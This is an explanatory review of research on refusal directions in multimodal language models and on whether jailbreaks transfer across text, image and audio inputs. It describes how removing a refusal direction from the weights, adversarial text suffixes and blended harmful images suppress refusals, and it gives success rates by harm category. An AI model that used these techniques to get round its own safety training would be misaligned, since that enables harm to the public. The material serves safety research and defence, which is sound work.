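Text, images and sound enter a multimodal model by different routes, but they all reach the same language model, which answers or refuses. If every refusal depends on one feature inside that language model, an attack that suppresses the feature could work in any modality.

Such a feature could exist even if no single change to the input suppresses it in every modality. If such a change exists, an attacker might be unable to find it without the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models keep private.

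### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this feature in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless written instructions and averaged its internal representations just after each kind of instruction. The difference between the two averages gives the refusal direction:

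r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They then removed the part of every representation that lay along this direction. If representations had only two numbers and the refusal direction lay along the first, this would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the representations, the models refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

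Removing the direction worked better on some models than others. On 159 HarmBench requests, it raised the ASR on three Qwen models from under 10% to about 80%. On three Llama 2 models, the ASR rose from almost zero to between 4% and 23% with the default system prompt, and to between 61% and 80% without it. Some of Llama 2's refusals may therefore depend on something other than this direction.

An input can also suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found a text suffix that got Qwen 1.8B to answer harmful requests. The suffix reduced the component of a harmful request's representation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction usually drew on the harmful instruction, but with the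 effective suffix they drew on the suffix instead.

This is good evidence that an important feature exists and that text can suppress it, but the suffix analysis covers only one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues call their main result an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also don't know whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

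### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing a request because it was unsafe or too vague. The directions differed, although the safety-related ones were more similar to each other. Steering a model along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to each kind and affect the style of the refusal.

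*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two other challenges to the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. Similarly, *MMAligner* found that models mostly recognised harmful requests with images as harmful but often didn't refuse them.

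A shared core would be enough to give the modalities a common weakness, but an attack might have to suppress several directions to exploit it. One successful jailbreak might also work by hiding the harm, and another by blocking the refusal.

### Do images and speech use the same feature?

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed refusal directions from text alone and tested them on images. When they amplified the component along these directions, models usually refused more unsafe images than safe ones, so the text directions carried some information about whether an image was safe.

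However, safe images also had a large component along the direction. At one layer of Gemma 3, amplifying this component made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average representation of plain, randomly coloured images, which removed much of what all images have in common. After this, unsafe images moved towards the refusal side and safe images towards the acceptance side.

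With the correction and a few other adjustments, the method raised the share of unsafe images that five models refused from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5%. The models refused at most 10.3% of safe images. The method also increased refusals of requests with unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL 3.5. However, it seriously reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

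The low initial refusal rates are weak evidence of a safety problem, because the task was to caption the images, and describing an unsafe picture isn't necessarily harmful. Without any intervention, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe images, even though they had a large component along the text refusal direction. So an image can have a large component along that direction without triggering a refusal.

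Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) included audio in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. In three omni-models, they computed a separate refusal direction for each modality by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered. They describe the directions as "highly aligned" across modalities, especially at the final layer. This is the most direct evidence that text, images and audio share a refusal feature. But at the final layer, the model is about to produce its first word. If most refusals begin with similar words, their representations might match there even if the model recognised the harm differently in each modality.

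The researchers also found that images and sounds shift representations away from those of the equivalent text, in a direction they call drift. Image-only inputs drifted furthest in the model they plotted. As drift increased, refused and answered requests became harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, and the ASR rose. Subtracting some of the drift generally lowered the ASR, even though the researchers had made the drift vector perpendicular to the refusal direction and so weren't directly adding refusal.

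One result fits this explanation poorly. The full method sets the strength of the correction separately for each model and type of input. For audio combined with text on MiniCPM-o-4.5, the settings either leave the drift unchanged or increase it, yet the reported ASR fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either drift works differently for these inputs or something else lowered the ASR.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared the text refusal direction with the average shift caused by adding an image, at three layers in each of five models. The cosine similarity averaged 0.35 (an angle of about 70 degrees), which is at least 15 times what random vectors would give, but most of the image shift lies outside the text refusal direction.

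LLaVA-1.5-7B always refused a set of harmful requests given as text, but refused only 15.9% of them when they came with a jailbreak image. Subtracting the average image shift raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 15.9%. These figures count only stock refusal phrases. When a language model scored the responses and also counted softer refusals, the models' refusal rate with images was between 81% and 95%, and subtracting the shift raised it by only 8 percentage points on average. So the images may have changed how the models worded their refusals much more than how often they refused.

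Together, these studies make it likely that the modalities share part of a refusal feature within each model, but they don't show that different models share one. Yin and colleagues could compare image shifts directly between only two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. The shifts were nearly perpendicular, and neither worked as a defence on the other model.

### Requests that safety training didn't cover

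The modalities could also share a weakness that comes from training. Developers pretrain a language model on a wide range of text, then give it safety training on a much narrower set of examples. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation.

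A model is vulnerable to harmful requests that it understands but doesn't reliably refuse. An attack therefore has to change a request enough that the model no longer reliably refuses it, but not so much that the model can't understand it. This would explain why distorting requests succeeded more often than repeating them unchanged in Best-of-N, and why Morse code failed on models that couldn't decode it.

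*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) found this pattern in images. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) It varied the strength of three image attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. Mildly altered images typically had a higher ASR than unaltered or strongly altered ones.

The gap between C and S may be wider for images and sound than for text. D'Incà and colleagues point out that unsafe multimodal examples are harder to collect than unsafe text, so models tend to inherit their safety from the language model with little extra training. Guo and colleagues accept that such data is scarce but don't think scarcity fully explains the problem. A model that refuses a written request has already learned to refuse that request's content, so they also want to explain why the refusal doesn't carry over to other modalities.

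### The evidence from blended words and pictures

In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar inputs in both text and images. For GPT-4, they blended a harmful word in the request with an unrelated word. For GPT-4V, the version that takes images, they blended a picture of something harmful with an unrelated picture. They rewrote the request to ask about both things in the blend. The table shows the ASR before and after these changes.

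| Type of request | GPT-4, text | GPT-4V, image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs or explosives | 0% → 13% | 0% → 63% |
| Drugs | 0% → 17% | 0% → 23% |
| Firearms and weapons | 0% → 24% | 12% → 47% |
| Hacking | 0% → 42% | 5% → 74% |
| Killing someone | 0% → 8% | 0% → 4% |
| Social violence | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0% → 13% | 0% → 23% |

Jeong and colleagues attribute the increases to inputs that fall outside the models' safety training. They argue that blending makes a model less certain that a request is malicious. According to the *Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool* (2025), they measured this uncertainty by asking the model to rate the request, so their evidence relies partly on the model's own report.

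The researchers also tried 45 images for each request, made by blending in five unrelated pictures at nine strengths each, and scored only the most harmful answer. The text attack used five unrelated words. Images may have done better partly because the attacker had more attempts, so the table doesn't show which modality is weaker.

It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity caused the increases. Adding noise to the pictures, or rotating or shearing them, did only slightly better than leaving them unaltered. Jeong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V's safety training already covered such changes but not blends. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained the model on, and the explanation would be circular if we judged a change unfamiliar because it worked.

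Another of their tests suggests a different explanation. Blending a picture of a bomb with one of a similar dangerous object, such as a petrol bomb, produced less harmful answers than blending it with an unrelated, harmless object. Both blends are strange pictures, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the difference. The harmless object may help the attack by making the whole request seem more innocent, which has more to do with meaning than with form.

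Even if Jeong and colleagues are right about the cause, their result is evidence only for the weak form of a universal augmentation, in which the attacker adapts one scheme to each modality, and not for a single fixed change. They blended letters in text and pixels in images, which are different changes based on the same general idea.

### Does safety training carry over?

If the modalities fully shared a refusal feature, safety training in one should protect the others. Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small omni-model, extra safety training on 1,000 examples that combined images and text, then measuring the ASR on several kinds of input. They did this separately with VLGuard, which contains examples of safe answers to imitate, and SPA-VL, which pairs better answers with worse ones so that the model learns to prefer the better.

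| Harmful requests in | No extra training | VLGuard training | SPA-VL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1% | 34.1% | 63.2% |
| Audio | 56.6% | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Audio and text | 48.8% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
| Video | 65.6% | 72.8% | 88.6% |

Training on VLGuard or SPA-VL, which contain only images and text, also made the model safer with audio. On a second audio benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 20.8% with VLGuard and to 31.8% with SPA-VL. Part of what the model learned about refusing must therefore apply to audio.

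But the model became less safe with video, even though video resembles images much more than audio does. We can't use how similar two modalities seem to predict how well safety training will carry over between them. The experiment used one small model and little training data, so more training might change the pattern. Grading is a smaller concern, because the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.8% of a sample of 550 answers from the wider study.

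Training one model on all the modalities together doesn't by itself make it equally safe in each. All three models that Guo and colleagues tested take text, images, audio and video. The largest, Qwen3-Omni, had an ASR of 20.8% for audio but 83.8% for images and 74.4% for video. The small Qwen model had a much higher ASR for audio, 56.6%, but about the same ASR for images. Newer or larger models can therefore become safer in one modality without becoming much safer in another.

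The earlier results were also mixed. A text-only defence protected Chameleon from optimised images, but some audio models were much less safe in speech than in text. Safety training carries over between modalities often enough to suggest that they share something, but a developer who trains in only one can't assume that the others are safe.

### Why a shared feature doesn't give a shared attack

Suppose that refusal in some model really does depend on one direction r, and that the model refuses whenever the component along r is large enough. A small change δ to an input in modality m then changes that component by roughly

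r · (Jₘδ)

Here Jₘ is a matrix that describes how small changes to the input affect the model's representation. For an image or a recording, the change of a given size that most lowers the component along r points along −Jₘᵀr. The direction r is the same for both, but Jₘ differs because pixels and sound waves pass through different encoders, so there is no reason to expect the best change to an image to resemble the best change to a recording. The formula doesn't apply to text, which can't change by small amounts.

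Jₘ also depends on the input, so two requests in the same modality may need different changes. This makes the failure to find a universal audio augmentation less surprising. The model could still have a shared refusal feature despite all those failures, because the feature determines what an attack must change inside the model, but not which changes to the input will do that.

The weaknesses that encoders inherit also differ between modalities. As Jain and colleagues explain, a tiny change to a waveform that fools an audio classifier can also fool the audio encoder of a multimodal model. An image encoder doesn't take waveforms as input, so that attack has no counterpart in images. Researchers know much less about audio. Of 65 studies whose results Jain and colleagues compile, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

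A single attack based on mismatched generalisation has a similar problem. Odd capitals, a blended picture and a strange accent may all be unfamiliar to a model, but knowing this doesn't give an attacker one change that works for all three kinds of input. Safety training could also have different gaps in each modality. For example, it might include plenty of misspelled harmful requests but few whispered ones. Best-of-N can exploit such gaps even if they differ between modalities.

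The refusal direction is most useful to someone who has the model's weights, but that person can edit the weights and doesn't need a universal input. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in open models this way, with little effect on most measures of ability. If refusals of image and speech requests depend on the same direction, the edit should weaken those too. An attacker on a closed model can't edit the weights or measure the direction. A direction measured on an open model may not match the closed model's, even if the two models' representations have converged in other ways.

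The attacker could instead change the meaning of the request, which every encoder is trained to preserve. This is probably why persuasive text prompts still worked when Chen and colleagues had them read aloud. Changing the meaning is the most plausible way for one attack to exploit a shared weakness, but it wouldn't be an augmentation.
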